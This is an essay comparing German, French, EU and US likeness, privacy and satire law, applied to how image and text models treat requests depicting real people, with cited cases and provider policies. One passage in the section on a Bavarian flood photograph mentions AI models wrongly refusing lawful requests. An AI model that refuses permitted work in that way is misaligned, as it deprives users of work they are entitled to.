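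The larger problem with an opt-out is that nobody has to give a reason for using it. A president who dislikes cartoons can opt out as easily as an actress who fears fake nudes, so politicians get a veto that no court in the three countries would give them. A town councillor who has never heard of the opt-out gets no protection from it. In October 2025, after users had made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. with Sora, OpenAI went further and said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). Taken literally, that is stricter than even the French rule for newspapers.

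OpenAI's current general rule does not depend on whether a person is famous. The table compares it with the rules of three other services. OpenAI's rule comes from its *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November. The Midjourney and Character.AI rules come from *OpenAI Usage Policies* by ConductAtlas, a policy tracker. The Google Ads rule comes from Schwartz (2026), *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI*.

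| Service | Rule | What fame changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use of a likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about authenticity; no political campaigning | Nothing directly |
| Midjourney | No images for political campaigns or to influence an election | Nothing directly, but the rule mostly affects pictures of politicians |
| Character.AI | No impersonation, and no use of a likeness without permission or outside permissible contexts | Nothing; the rule names public figures and private individuals alike |
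| Google Ads | No AI impersonation of public figures, even with disclosure | Adds an express ban |

OpenAI's confusion test is close to the German test for doubles, and it allows an obvious cartoon of anyone. It does little to protect a private person whose colleagues share a humiliating but obviously fake picture, although OpenAI separately prohibits harassment. Google's stricter rule is easier to defend for advertising than it would be for an image model, because an advertisement that uses a famous person's face normally needs consent anyway.

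Written rules are also only a rough guide to what models do. Columbia Journalism Review reported that in late 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six generators for pictures of fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok permitted everything, Sora was highly restrictive, and ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York.

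OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, classes political and other sensitive deepfakes of real people as violations. OpenAI checks the prompt, any uploaded image and the finished picture. It tested the standard mode with 3,112 prompts it had written to provoke violations of any kind. The model produced 685 violating images, and the filters caught 658. OpenAI gives no separate figure for real people, so the result is weak evidence about politicians. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated in October tests that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, had run on six image generators in the spring. They found that only one company had made real safety improvements.

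### A list of names or a test of role and situation

A list of famous names is fast and inexpensive to use, gives consistent results, and prevents users from getting around it by claiming that their request is satire. Outsiders can also test it by typing in names, as the Tow Center did.

But such a block list copies the absolute class that Germany abandoned. German courts put Caroline in that class and let magazines print almost anything about her public life. A block list also classifies people by who they are, but it prevents almost all depictions of them, including criticism of how a politician governs. Both methods ignore what the picture shows. A list also goes out of date quickly as officials leave office and unknown people win elections, and somebody still has to decide whether a television chef or a YouTuber with two million followers belongs on it.

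A test based on role and situation fits the law better. It would depend on the person's public role, whether the requested scene concerns that role, and how far the scene reaches into private life. A picture of a finance minister asleep at a budget debate would pass easily, but one of him at his daughter's hospital bed would not. If a request passes, the person's lack of consent should not block it, but the model must still consider whether the picture would deceive people.

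This approach is somewhat vague. Two users with the same request may get different answers, and a developer cannot easily explain why. The European Court of Human Rights criticised the German seclusion test because people could not tell in advance when it protected them. But modern models can interpret a scene much better than the word filters of 2022 could, and a developer can publish worked examples. A list of names could still help by prompting the model to check the person's role, though the scene would decide the answer.

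### Candidates, councillors, bystanders and children

**Candidates** hold no office yet, but voters have as much reason to discuss them as to discuss incumbents, and the Supreme Court applied the *Sullivan* rule to them in 1971. Candidates also use these tools. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a video that Jasmine Crockett, a congresswoman, posted in December 2025, in which an AI-generated baby version of her accuses a baby Donald Trump of rigging Texas elections. A ban on campaign material would arguably stop this video, although it is plainly a cartoon and she consented to her own depiction. A better rule would allow caricatures of candidates and be strictest about realistic depictions of them saying things they never said, especially in the last days before a vote, when there is little time to correct them.

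**Local officials** are public in a narrower way. The US Supreme Court held in 1966 that "public official" covers at least those government employees who have, or seem to have, substantial responsibility for public affairs. That includes a mayor but probably not her receptionist. A model will often not recognise either name, so it has to rely on the user's description. It should allow comment on what the mayor does in office and treat the rest of her life as private. It should also be more cautious about realistic fakes of local officials than their modest fame suggests, because a small town may have no newspaper left to expose them. Howard's presentation to California legislators, *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, describes how an adversary could use public footage of an election official to fake a video giving false voting instructions.

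**People briefly in the news** are the "relative persons" of older German law, and most did not choose the attention. In 1952, escaped convicts held James Hill's family hostage in their home. *Life* magazine later presented a play as the family's story, with photographs of actors in the house performing scenes of violence that had never happened. In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), the Supreme Court required the family to prove actual malice because the subject was of public interest. It is unclear how far that requirement still applies to private people after *Gertz*.

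German law gives people known for a single event better protection as time passes. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped a television film about an accomplice in the murder of several soldiers, because he was due for release and the film would have hindered his return to society. The public's claim to information about a convict can therefore weaken with time, even though its claim in Mitterrand's case grew stronger. Models handle this badly by default because their training data captures a person at the height of the publicity. The data may cover someone's arrest in detail but omit the acquittal. A model should therefore link such a person only to the event that made her known, and give that link less weight as time passes.

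**Children of celebrities** should not inherit their parents' status. The German Constitutional Court's extra protection for pictures of Caroline with her children supports this, and Jang writes that OpenAI chose tighter limits whenever a decision involved under-18s. The protection need not be absolute. In 2013 the Bundesgerichtshof allowed a picture of Caroline's daughter Alexandra, then still a minor, from a figure skating competition she had taken part in. But that was a real photograph of a public performance, while a scene that a model invents from a famous child's life records no real event. If the child grows up and runs for office or acts in a film, the model should judge requests by that public role rather than by her parents' status.

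## Judging newsworthiness

A picture can be lawful without its subject's consent if the public learns something worth knowing from it. Newspapers depend on this principle because people who have done something wrong rarely consent to being pictured. German, French and American courts all accept it, but German and French judges consider what a particular picture of a particular person adds to public debate, while American judges mostly leave that question to editors.

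The hardest requests for an image model to judge come from people who have a real story but no photograph. For example, a reporter may have read sworn testimony that the director of a city hospital shredded patients' complaints in his office one night. No camera recorded it, so she asks for a realistic picture of him, by name, feeding papers into the shredder. The story is obviously newsworthy, but it is much less obvious whether a generated picture of it would be.

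### The European criteria

On 7 February 2012, the European Court of Human Rights decided two German cases that still shape the debate. One was Princess Caroline's complaint about the skiing photograph. The other, *Axel Springer v. Germany*, began when the tabloid *Bild* reported that police had arrested a television actor, known for playing a police superintendent, for possessing cocaine at Munich's beer festival. German courts banned most of the coverage, but the European Court found that the bans violated freedom of expression. According to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin, the court thought the bans could have a chilling effect.

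In Caroline's case the European Court of Human Rights set out the criteria that national judges should weigh:

- **Contribution to a debate of general interest.** Politics and crime qualify, and sport and the performing arts can too. A president's rumoured marital difficulties and a famous singer's money troubles did not.
- **How well known the person is, and what the report is about.** A politician's official conduct is at one end of the scale and an unknown person's private life at the other.
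- **Prior conduct.** Earlier publication of the same picture counts here, but someone who has cooperated with the press before does not lose all protection.
- **Content, form and consequences of the publication.** This includes how the picture portrays the person and how widely it circulates.
- **Circumstances of the picture.** Judges consider whether the person consented, whether the photographer used trickery and how serious the intrusion was.

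When a publisher brings the complaint, the Court also considers how the journalists got their information, whether it was true and how severe the penalty was.

The Court assigns no weights to these criteria, and it needs strong reasons to overrule national judges who have applied them properly. German and French judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same photograph without either country violating the Convention.

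Caroline's lawyers pointed out that a magazine could pass off any holiday picture as news by adding a few sentences about a public event. The Court replied that Germany's Constitutional Court had already ruled out articles that were merely a pretext for a photograph. In practice, this limit is fairly generous to magazines. In a later case about another holiday picture of Caroline and her husband, the article discussed a trend among wealthy people to rent out their holiday homes. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the German courts' view that this was a subject of general interest, and did not consider its link to the photograph purely artificial. A model that accepted links this loose would rarely classify an article as a pretext.

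### France: a secret son and the relevance rule

In 2005 *Paris Match* printed an interview with Nicole Coste, who said Prince Albert of Monaco was the father of her young son. The article included photographs of the prince holding the boy. French courts found a breach of privacy and ordered the magazine to pay €50,000 and publish a statement about the judgment, according to Voorhoof (2016), in *European Court of Human Rights*. The courts reasoned that the article did not contribute to any public debate because the boy could not inherit the throne.

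In *Couderc and Hachette Filipacchi v. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. It accepted that the interview contained much purely private detail, but held that the French judges should have assessed the article as a whole. Monaco is a hereditary monarchy, and the boy appeared to be the unmarried prince's only child. If Albert had married Coste, the question of the boy's legitimacy could have arisen, however unlikely that was. How Albert treated mother and child also gave the public some insight into how he handled his responsibilities.

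The judgment is quite protective of the press. An article only needs to be capable of contributing to a debate, even if most of it is about something else. Journalists may also start a new debate. A model that checked whether a subject was already in the news would miss much of what the Court protects.

The Court also had reasons specific to the photographs. Coste had supplied them voluntarily, they did not distort the prince's image, and they supported the truth of her account. An invented picture of Albert with a baby would not have supported her account, because anyone could make one whether or not the story was true.

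French courts developed their own rule about how a picture must relate to the news. The press may show people involved in a current event without their consent, but only if the picture is directly linked to the information it illustrates. A plain portrait or a photograph from another occasion can meet this requirement, provided the publisher does not distort its meaning.

Even a newsworthy image may not attack human dignity. In 2000 the Cour de cassation ruled against magazines that had shown the body of Claude Érignac, the murdered prefect of Corsica, lying in the street. Two months later it ruled for a magazine that had shown an injured survivor of the 1995 bombing at the Saint-Michel station in Paris, because the photograph was neither sensational nor indecent.

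Judges can also remove a picture and leave the story in place. Without asking his family, a French magazine published a photograph of a young man whom kidnappers had tortured and killed. The Paris Court of Appeal ordered the magazine to black out the photograph but left the article and the other pictures untouched. Tomlinson (2016) explains in *Case Law, Strasbourg* that the European Court counted this limited remedy in France's favour. A model can similarly help a user write about a crime but decline to generate a picture of the victim.

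### A student on Sylt

A recent German case shows how the criteria work when the news is important but the person is unknown. At Whitsun 2024, several dozen people were partying at a club on Sylt, a North Sea island popular with wealthy Germans. Some of them sang "Germany for the Germans, foreigners out" to the tune of the dance hit "L'Amour toujours". A friend filmed a student singing at least the second half of the slogan, and the video went viral.

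Over four days Germany's best-selling tabloid ran nine articles showing her unpixelated face, sometimes in large close-ups cut from the video. At first it also printed her first name and abbreviated surname. She lost her job as an influencer's assistant and told the court she no longer dared to go out. The newspaper eventually accepted an injunction against its text but continued to defend the pictures.

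The newspaper lost on 20 February 2025. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Bildberichterstattung wegen Prangerwirkung* (2025), the judges first rejected the argument that she had consented by singing into the camera, since letting a friend film her was not consent to publication in a national newspaper. They then conceded that the incident was politically important, because it suggested that hostility to foreigners ran through every social class, and that the press had to be able to report it whether or not the singing was a crime.

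The newspaper lost because of how it used the pictures. The judges thought that a pixelated video, which would undoubtedly have been lawful, would have informed readers equally well. Much of the coverage also focused on individuals rather than the spread of racism. By singling out one singer from a crowd and making her the face of the scandal, the newspaper had put her in what German lawyers call a pillory. The fact that the video had already gone viral did not excuse the newspaper, since each further unlawful publication added to the injury.

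German courts leave it to editors to decide whether an article needs a picture. The newspaper's best objection was that a judge who rules that a pixelated video would have done just as well seems to be making that decision for the editor. On appeal, OLG München agreed in *Berichterstattung über ausländerfeindliche Ausfälle auf einer Party* (2025) that judges may not test whether a picture is needed, but held that they must still weigh the newspaper's interest against the student's.

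The appeal judges then examined that interest closely. The newspaper had argued that only the unpixelated video showed prosperous young people singing without objection from other guests. The student's face showed neither her income nor the other guests' reactions. She was also not prosperous, and by then she was receiving legal aid.

Several other factors favoured her. She was young and held no public role, and she had sung for a few seconds over loud music, so only people nearby could understand her. The newspaper could not prove its claim that she had sung the whole slogan. Prosecutors had closed their investigation, and after a year the story was much less topical. The main factors in the newspaper's favour were that the subject was important and that she had not been in a recognisably private situation. The court dismissed the appeal on 25 June 2025, and OLG München's *Berichterstattung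 über ausländerfeindliche Ausfälle auf Party* (2025) made the decision final.

A man who gave a Hitler salute at the same party lost his case against coverage that identified him. The Munich judges thought he had singled himself out, because people could see the gesture from a distance and no other guest in the video made it. The student had done the same as many others, or somewhat less.

Weighing a picture's value is hard to distinguish from testing whether an article needs it, and an editor on a deadline would struggle to apply the distinction. The outcome still seems right, since nine articles with close-ups were heavy coverage for a few seconds of singing. The Munich judges also don't object to identifying pictures in general. OLG München's *Zulässige Veröffentlichung eines Bildnisses eines Unternehmers auf dem Weg zum Gerichtstermin* (2026) allowed the press to show a businessman on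 his way to a court hearing. The picture did not need any news value of its own, because the accompanying text can supply it.

If someone wants to illustrate an essay about the party on Sylt, an image model can draw a crowd with invented faces, which is a simple equivalent of pixelation.

### United States: editors decide, within limits

American law gives publishers much more freedom. Under California's likeness statute, nobody needs consent to use a person's likeness in connection with news, public affairs, a sports broadcast or a political campaign. A candidate can therefore put her opponent's face on a leaflet without violating the statute. New York's statute has no such list, but the state's judges reached a similar result by deciding that newsworthy publications are not "trade", even if the publisher makes money from them.

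New York's highest court applied the newsworthiness exception broadly in *Messenger v. Gruner + Jahr* (2000). A teen magazine had used photographs of a 14-year-old model to illustrate a letter from a girl who had got drunk and had sex with three men. The model had nothing to do with the letter and complained that readers would think she had written it. She lost because the column was newsworthy, the photographs had a real relationship to its subject, and the article was not an advertisement in disguise. A French court would very probably have found that the magazine had distorted the meaning of the photographs.

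Judges defer in this way partly because they doubt their own ability to make editorial decisions. In *Shulman v. Group W Productions* (1998), a television crew had filmed a badly injured woman during her rescue from a car accident. California's Supreme Court held that the broadcast was newsworthy, though it let her sue over the recording made inside the rescue helicopter. The court applied a considerably looser test of newsworthiness than the Munich judges did. The broadcasters did not have to prove that they needed her face or words to tell the story, as long as these were logically connected to a subject of legitimate public interest.

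Courts defer less to publishers when they invent things. In *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983), the actor Clint Eastwood sued the *National Enquirer* over an allegedly false story about his love life. A California appeals court held that the statute's news exemption does not protect knowing or reckless falsehoods. In 1967 New York's highest court ruled for the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn against the publisher of a children's biography of him full of invented scenes and dialogue. In 2017 a New York appeals court let Christopher Porco, a convicted murderer, pursue a claim over a television film that he said fictionalised his case.

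These decisions matter more for AI models than *Messenger* does. The teenage magazine used real photographs in a misleading context, whereas an AI model asked to show the hospital director at his shredder has to invent the whole scene. The reporter can reasonably answer that she relies on sworn testimony and does not believe the story is false. But the testimony probably does not describe his expression, so a picture of him smirking would add something she has no evidence for.

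*Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977) set another limit, which applies even to accurate coverage. Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, asked a television reporter at an Ohio county fair not to film his act, which lasted about 15 seconds. The reporter returned the next day and filmed all of it, and the station showed it on the evening news with friendly comments. Ohio's highest court held that the station was free to report on a matter of public interest. The US Supreme Court reversed five to four because showing the whole act threatened Zacchini's income, but it made clear that merely reporting on the performance would not raise the same problem.

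Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that the station had used the film in an ordinary news report, and that editors who feared liability would switch to words or still pictures. He had a point about Zacchini, whose act was too short to show in part. The majority's reasoning is more persuasive for a longer performance. If a blogger reviewing a concert asks an AI model for a realistic three-minute video of the singer performing her current hit, the result could replace something she sells, whereas a still picture of her on stage could not.

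The NO FAKES Act would add a relevance test to American law. The version introduced in April 2025 exempted a digital replica in a genuine news report only if the replica was the report's subject or materially relevant to it. This test is closer to the French rule than to the one in *Messenger*.

### A generated scene records nothing

All these rules developed around pictures of real events. The photograph of Albert with his son and the video from Sylt were evidence, but a generated picture of the hospital director is not, because everything true in it apart from his face comes from the reporter's prompt, and the model made up the rest. On this view, the news exceptions should not apply to generated scenes, and the reporter should publish her story with an ordinary portrait.

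This goes too far, because news pictures also help readers understand events. American federal courts prohibit photography during criminal trials, and German and French courts also keep cameras out of most hearings. Newspapers therefore print drawings of defendants, which are useful even though an artist made them. A diagram of a collision can show where each car was more clearly than a photograph of the wreckage. The European Court has also repeatedly held that judges should not tell journalists which reporting techniques to use.

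However, a realistic image model has to fill in every detail, whereas a courtroom artist draws what she has seen and a good diagram leaves out what its maker does not know. In 2009 the media company Next Media released a computer animation of Tiger Woods's car crash. It showed his car hitting a fire hydrant, which was well established, and his wife chasing the car with a golf club, which was not. The animation was crude enough that few viewers could have mistaken it for film, but today's models could make the same guess look like security-camera footage.

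A generated picture can therefore have news value to the extent that its details come from evidence and viewers can tell it is a reconstruction. A sketch generated from a reporter's description of what she saw in court is quite close to a courtroom artist's drawing. But if she asks for a photograph of a conversation nobody witnessed, the news value is in her text, and the picture only gives viewers false confidence.

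Plain portraits raise fewer problems. European courts often let newspapers illustrate a story with a neutral picture from another occasion, since it only shows readers who the story is about. A generated picture of a minister at a lectern could serve the same purpose without seriously implying that a particular event took place. There is little need for one when real photographs of ministers are so easy to find, but it seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

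### What a request reveals

A model can apply some of the courts' criteria quite well and others hardly at all.

| What courts consider | Can the model see it? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest of the topic | Usually | Judge the topic itself, including stories not yet in the headlines |
| The person's role | Usually, for people in the news | Search for it, or rely on the user's description |
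| Relevance of the scene | Yes | Compare the requested scene with the story |
| Truth of the scene | Partly | Search for the event, or ask what the user's evidence is |
| Prior conduct | Partly | Consider what the person has said or done in public |
| How someone obtained the picture | Only if the user uploads one, and then rarely | Be careful with pictures that look secretly taken |
| The publisher's care | No | Avoid adding damaging details that the user did not supply |
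| Actual audience and consequences | No | Estimate them from the scene and any stated use |

Relevance is probably the most useful of these. If the story is about shredded complaints, a picture of the director at a shredder is relevant, but one of him drunk at home is not. A model can detect this mismatch from the request alone, without relying on the user to be honest about where the picture will appear. Because a user could invent a story to fit the picture, the model should also check the facts where it can.

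A model should not require a press card, because the European criteria concern what a publication contributes, and a blogger or a patients' group can contribute as much as a newspaper. The model also could not verify the card.

The blind spots at the bottom of the table also affect photographers, who often do not know where their pictures will end up. During a flood in Bavaria in June 2024, a freelance photographer photographed a man shovelling mud off his balcony and passed the picture to a press agency's archive. It later appeared in a newspaper article, a political party's social media post and an advertisement for a television programme. The man sued the photographer and lost. The court held in *Zulässige Weitergabe einer Aufnahme an Presseagentur* (OLG München, 2024) that photographers have no general duty to check how an archive will use their pictures. The newsrooms that publish them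 are normally responsible for protecting the people shown. If photographers had to check, cautious ones would hold back lawful pictures, just as an AI model does when it wrongly refuses a request.

A developer could cite this case only with some care. The photographer worked regularly for a press agency, and the judges relied on his role in a free press. An image model open to everyone does not obviously qualify for the exception that protected him. The judges also read "distribute" in section 22 of the KUG broadly, so that giving a digital picture to even one person normally counts, because the person depicted loses control over it. On that reading, a user who sends a realistic fake of his mayor to his brother has distributed it, and a developer that delivers a portrait to a user may have done so too.

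The case is still a good reason not to demand proof of careful publication before generating anything. The model can concentrate on what it controls, the content and style of the picture. For the hospital director, it should offer an obvious drawing of him at the shredder that keeps to the testimony, or a realistic picture of the machine and a pile of papers with nobody there. It should decline to make something that looks like a photograph taken in his office that night. The reporter can still publish everything she knows without leading readers to think that someone photographed the scene.

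## Telling satire and art from deception

A comedian asks a video model for a clip of a finance minister announcing a tax on houseplants. He wants it to look like an ordinary press conference, with flags and microphones. The clip is about taxation and a serving minister, not anyone's private life, so her lack of consent should not count for much. But someone who sees ten seconds of it on a phone could believe the announcement is real.

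People often confuse three largely separate questions about such requests: whether the work is expressive, whether viewers would take it for real, and whether a label solves the problem. The comedian's clip is satire but might still fool people. Even if a label prevented that, it would not make every portrayal acceptable.

Courts rarely spend long on whether a work is expressive, because almost every work is. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court counts as art any free creative composition in which people express what they have felt, learned or experienced, and a skilful hoax could meet that definition. Users can also call anything satire. The more important questions are usually what viewers will believe and how badly the portrayal hurts the person in it.

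### Germany: an obvious joke with a doctored face

A magazine's photomontage of Ron Sommer, the head of Deutsche Telekom, was an obvious joke. It showed him in a business suit, sitting unconcerned on a crumbling magenta T, with his photographed head on another man's body. Sommer complained about his face rather than the T. He said the magazine had subtly given him fleshier cheeks, a heavier chin and paler skin. The magazine admitted only to stretching the head by about 5%, for technical reasons.

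Two lower courts ruled for Sommer, but the Bundesgerichtshof ruled against him. It reasoned that judges must assess a satirical picture as a whole, and that any reader could see this one was a montage. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that judgment in *BVerfG 1 BvR 240/04* (2005). German courts separate a satire's core message from its form, and they judge the form more leniently because satire works by exaggeration. The constitutional judges did not object to the core message, which was that Sommer sat untroubled on top of his company's problems. They objected to the photographed face, which they treated as a separate factual claim. Readers who knew that he had never sat on a giant letter still had no way of knowing that someone had changed his chin.

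A caricature differs from a hidden alteration because viewers can see the distortion. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, freedom of opinion does not protect the false information in a hidden alteration, even if it appears in a satire, flatters the person or was made without meaning any harm. The judges left open whether Sommer's face had changed enough to matter, since an alteration that only a very attentive observer would notice might be too trivial. They sent the case back to the Federal Court of Justice, where Sommer won later that year.

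The Bundesgerichtshof's original view has some merit. Few readers of a business magazine look closely at a manager's chin, and satirists should not have to get every proportion right. But the constitutional judges' distinction is very useful for image models, which generate the whole face. Viewers of a photorealistic picture of the finance minister riding a snail will see that the scene is absurd, but may still believe that she has aged ten years. Applied strictly, the ruling would make every photorealistic portrait suspect, because no model reproduces a face exactly. The allowance for trivial changes should cover most of these portraits. It would not cover a request to make the minister look bloated and ill in what otherwise passes for a press photograph, though a model can give the user the same insult as a drawing.

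### Germany: the *Esra* scale for written portrayals

Novels raise a different problem, because readers expect invention but may not know which parts are invented. In 2003 the German writer Maxim Biller published *Esra*, a novel narrated by a writer about his love affair with an actress. Biller's former girlfriend and her mother recognised themselves and sued. In the original version, the actress and her mother had won the same prizes as the claimants, the German Film Award and the Right Livelihood Award. A revised version replaced these with invented prizes, but the courts found that too many other details still matched, and banned the book.

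The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 13 June 2007* (2007) lifted the ban as far as it rested on the mother's claim and upheld it for the former girlfriend. The judges reasoned in roughly the following steps:

1. Readers who know the circumstances must readily recognise the person. It is not enough that a diligent literary scholar could work out who inspired a character. Recognition by acquaintances can be enough, since otherwise only celebrities would have any protection.
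2. Courts must presume that a novel is fiction, even when its characters have recognisable models. Nobody has a right not to inspire a character. The presumption does not help an author who takes a factual report and calls it a novel.
3. Courts must then weigh how serious the injury is. Minor injuries do not justify a ban, and neither does the mere possibility of a serious one.

The Federal Constitutional Court set out a sliding scale for this weighing. The injury is more serious the more closely a character resembles the real person, and the author has to fictionalise more the further the story enters specially protected areas of life.

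The mother lost because the presumption of fiction covered even the novel's portrait of her character as a depressed alcoholic who bullies her family. The daughter won because the novel described her sex life and her relationship with her seriously ill child through a narrator who seemed to have been there. According to IRIS Merlin's summary of a later decision, a realistic and detailed account of an author's own experiences is a typical case in which readers take a story as a report.

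Three of the eight judges dissented. A contributor to Verfassungsblog later called the ban a grave mistake, arguing that banning a book erodes human dignity more than it protects it. This seems right as a warning about bans, which take the whole work away from everyone, but it applies less to a rule that would have led Biller to change the book before publishing it. Language models are usually used at that earlier stage.

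Suppose a man asks a model for a short story about his former partner Jana, a children's nurse in Leipzig who left him for a colleague. He wants to put it on his blog.

| What he asks for | Would her acquaintances recognise her? | How intimate is it? | What the scale suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse in an unnamed town leaves the narrator | Probably not | Slightly | Write it |
| Jana, her hospital and their quarrels about money | Yes | Moderately | Write it with another name and workplace |
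| The same, with her miscarriage and her medication | Yes | Very | Leave out the medical facts, or build a different character |
| An engineer in Portugal has a miscarriage and leaves her husband | Probably not | Very, but no longer about Jana | Write it |

The scale suits a language model better than most likeness doctrine does, because the request usually contains both the identifying details and the intimate ones. The model can apply the scale without verifying which details are true, because Jana's colleagues will not know either and will believe the miscarriage happened whether or not it did.

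That points to a weakness in the scale. Changing a few facts about someone readers still recognise can make things worse for her. American defamation law accounts for this better. In 2009 a Georgia jury awarded $100,000 to a woman whose former friend had based a character in the novel *The Red Hat Club* on her. The character shared many details of her life but was also a promiscuous alcoholic. To help, a model should therefore first change the details that identify Jana, and avoid giving her invented vices while she remains recognisable.

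If he is writing only for himself, the story can do her little harm. Many people write bitter stories about a former partner and never show them to anyone. The model should normally write this one, and suggest the changes if he mentions his blog. Explicit sex scenes about a real person need a stricter rule.

### France: caricature and the montage offence

French judges reach similar results in cases about novels without applying a formula. In 2013 a Paris court ordered the novelist Christine Angot and her publisher to pay €40,000 to a woman whose family life Angot had used in *Les Petits*.

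When French judges developed the image right, they also developed an exception for caricature in pictures. The Cour de cassation held in 1998 that someone may reproduce another person's image as a caricature, within "the laws of the genre", only to make full use of freedom of expression. The case concerned lapel pins, and the exception gives little protection to a trader who merely sells pins with a funny face on them.

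Two later decisions show how much room French law leaves for satire. The satirical puppet show *Les Guignols de l'info* repeatedly mocked the head of Peugeot and his cars, and the company sued. In 2000 the Cour de cassation ruled for the broadcaster because the show created no risk that viewers would confuse satire with reality. In 2019 the court rejected a complaint by far-right leader Marine Le Pen about a television programme that had shown a cartoon poster comparing her to excrement. It held that an attack on dignity is not enough by itself to justify restricting expression.

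A joke does not excuse every picture, though. François Hollande won his case over holiday photographs with joking captions because the photographs themselves showed his private life. A cartoon of him buying cheese would not have raised that problem.

Realistic fakes fall under the montage offence in article 226-8 of the French Penal Code. Publishing generated images or speech of a person without consent can bring a year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 if published online. The usual and more sensible reading of the exception is that a fake is exempt if it is either obvious or disclosed. But the wording is clumsy, and a very literal reader could conclude that even an obvious fake needs a label.

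The article's test is whether viewers can tell how the clip was made, which is slightly different from whether they get the joke. Everyone might find a flawless video of a minister taxing houseplants ridiculous, but some viewers would think the minister had really filmed it as a joke. In France, the comedian would be wise to label the video or make it look less like film.

### United States: *Hustler* and the limits of parody

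In 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a fake advertisement in which the Baptist preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse while drunk. The page carried a small-print warning at the bottom not to take it seriously. Falwell sued for libel, for the use of his name and likeness, and for emotional distress. The jury rejected the libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the text as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for his distress.

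The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure cannot recover for the distress caused by a parody unless the parody contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice, the standard from *Sullivan*. Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed to America's long history of savage political cartoons. He thought punishing "outrageous" speech would let jurors impose their own tastes.

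The decision gives an obvious parody almost complete protection, however cruel it is, but it protects a realistic fake less. Falwell lost because the jury had found that nobody would believe the advertisement, and a jury might not find the same about the comedian's press conference. If reasonable viewers would take the clip as a record of what the minister said, the comedian has made a factual claim that he knows is false. She might still lose, because a tax on houseplants would hardly ruin her reputation. A clip of her admitting to bribery would put him at much greater legal risk, even if he called it satire.

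### Transformative use asks about money

American courts also have to decide when a work sold for profit may use a celebrity's likeness. California's Supreme Court created the leading test in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges, a comedy trio, in charcoal and sold the drawing on prints and T-shirts. The court asked whether the celebrities' likeness was raw material for something new or the substance of the work itself. It recognised Saderup's skill but found that he had contributed little beyond a faithful likeness, and it upheld an award of $75,000 in profits. It suggested that Andy Warhol's portraits of film stars might pass the test because they comment on celebrity. Two years later the same court protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human worms.

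Two federal appeals courts applied the test to video games in 2013. Electronic Arts had filled its college football games with players who matched real students in position, height, weight and shirt number. The Third Circuit ruled for former Rutgers quarterback Ryan Hart in *Hart v. Electronic Arts*, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for former Arizona State quarterback Sam Keller in *Keller*. Both courts stressed that the games showed the players doing what they were known for, in the setting where they had done it. The judges gave little weight to Electronic Arts' argument that users could alter the players' appearance, because the game still supplied a realistic copy to start from. One judge dissented in each case, arguing that the majority should have considered the creativity of the whole game.

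It would be a mistake for a developer to use the transformative use test to identify satire, even though the test rewards exaggeration and penalises plain realism. It was designed to determine whether someone is profiting from another person's fame, and is of little use in judging whether viewers will be misled. Saderup lost even though his drawing deceived nobody. A convincing fake of a minister confessing to a crime could easily count as transformative because so much of it is invented.

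The video game cases still help in judging a model that draws a footballer scoring in his club's stadium. The model adds very little of its own, and if its developer sold such pictures, the user's freedom to edit them would probably not protect the developer from liability.

### Films about real people

American judges give much more protection to people who tell a real person's story. Jeffrey Sarver, an army sergeant who disposed of bombs in Iraq, said that the hero of the film *The Hurt Locker* was based on him. A journalist had followed his unit, written a magazine article about him and then written the screenplay. In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled against Sarver because using California's right of publicity against the film would have restricted speech based on its content. The state lacked a strong enough reason to do that, since Sarver, unlike the football players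 or the human cannonball, had never tried to earn money from his identity.

Olivia de Havilland had earned money from her likeness for decades. In 2017 she sued over *Feud*, a television series in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. In the series she calls her sister a "bitch", though she had actually used the phrase "dragon lady". A California appeals court rejected her claims in 2018. It held that film-makers do not need permission to portray real people, and that a person portrayed in such a work "does not own history". It also found the changed insult close enough to what she had said.

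These decisions seem right, because otherwise the subjects of biographies could sell permission to the most flattering author. But viewers of both *Feud* and *Die Auserwählten* could see that they were watching actors. If a studio had generated de Havilland's own face and voice, some viewers would have taken the scene for old footage, and a performer would have lost a job. The studio would have had just as strong an argument for being free to tell her story, but a weaker one for using a copy of her to tell it.

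A model can follow the same distinction fairly easily. It should write a screenplay about a living film star, including invented dialogue, and it can generate scenes with a performer who does not look exactly like her. It should be more careful with a photorealistic scene that viewers could mistake for a lost interview.

### What a label changes

The legal effect of labels varies a lot. They look like an easy compromise because the comedian keeps his joke and the audience learns that it is a joke.

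| Rule | Effect of a clear AI label |
|---|---|
| German personality right | Ends the hidden deception that decided Sommer's case; does not replace consent or excuse intimate detail |
| French Penal Code, article 226-8 | Avoids the offence; a civil claim over the image remains possible |
| EU AI Act, article 50 | Satisfies a duty to disclose; makes nothing else lawful |
| US defamation law | Helps to show that reasonable viewers would not take the work as fact |
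| NO FAKES Act, if passed | No defence |

Article 50 has required disclosure of deepfakes since 2 August 2026. Developers whose systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. The disclosure must be clear and reach viewers by their first exposure to the content. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the publisher only has to disclose that the work contains generated material, without spoiling the work. A film could do this in its credits, but that would come too late for a ten-second clip. The deepfake rule covers only images, audio and video, so the story about Jana would not need a label.

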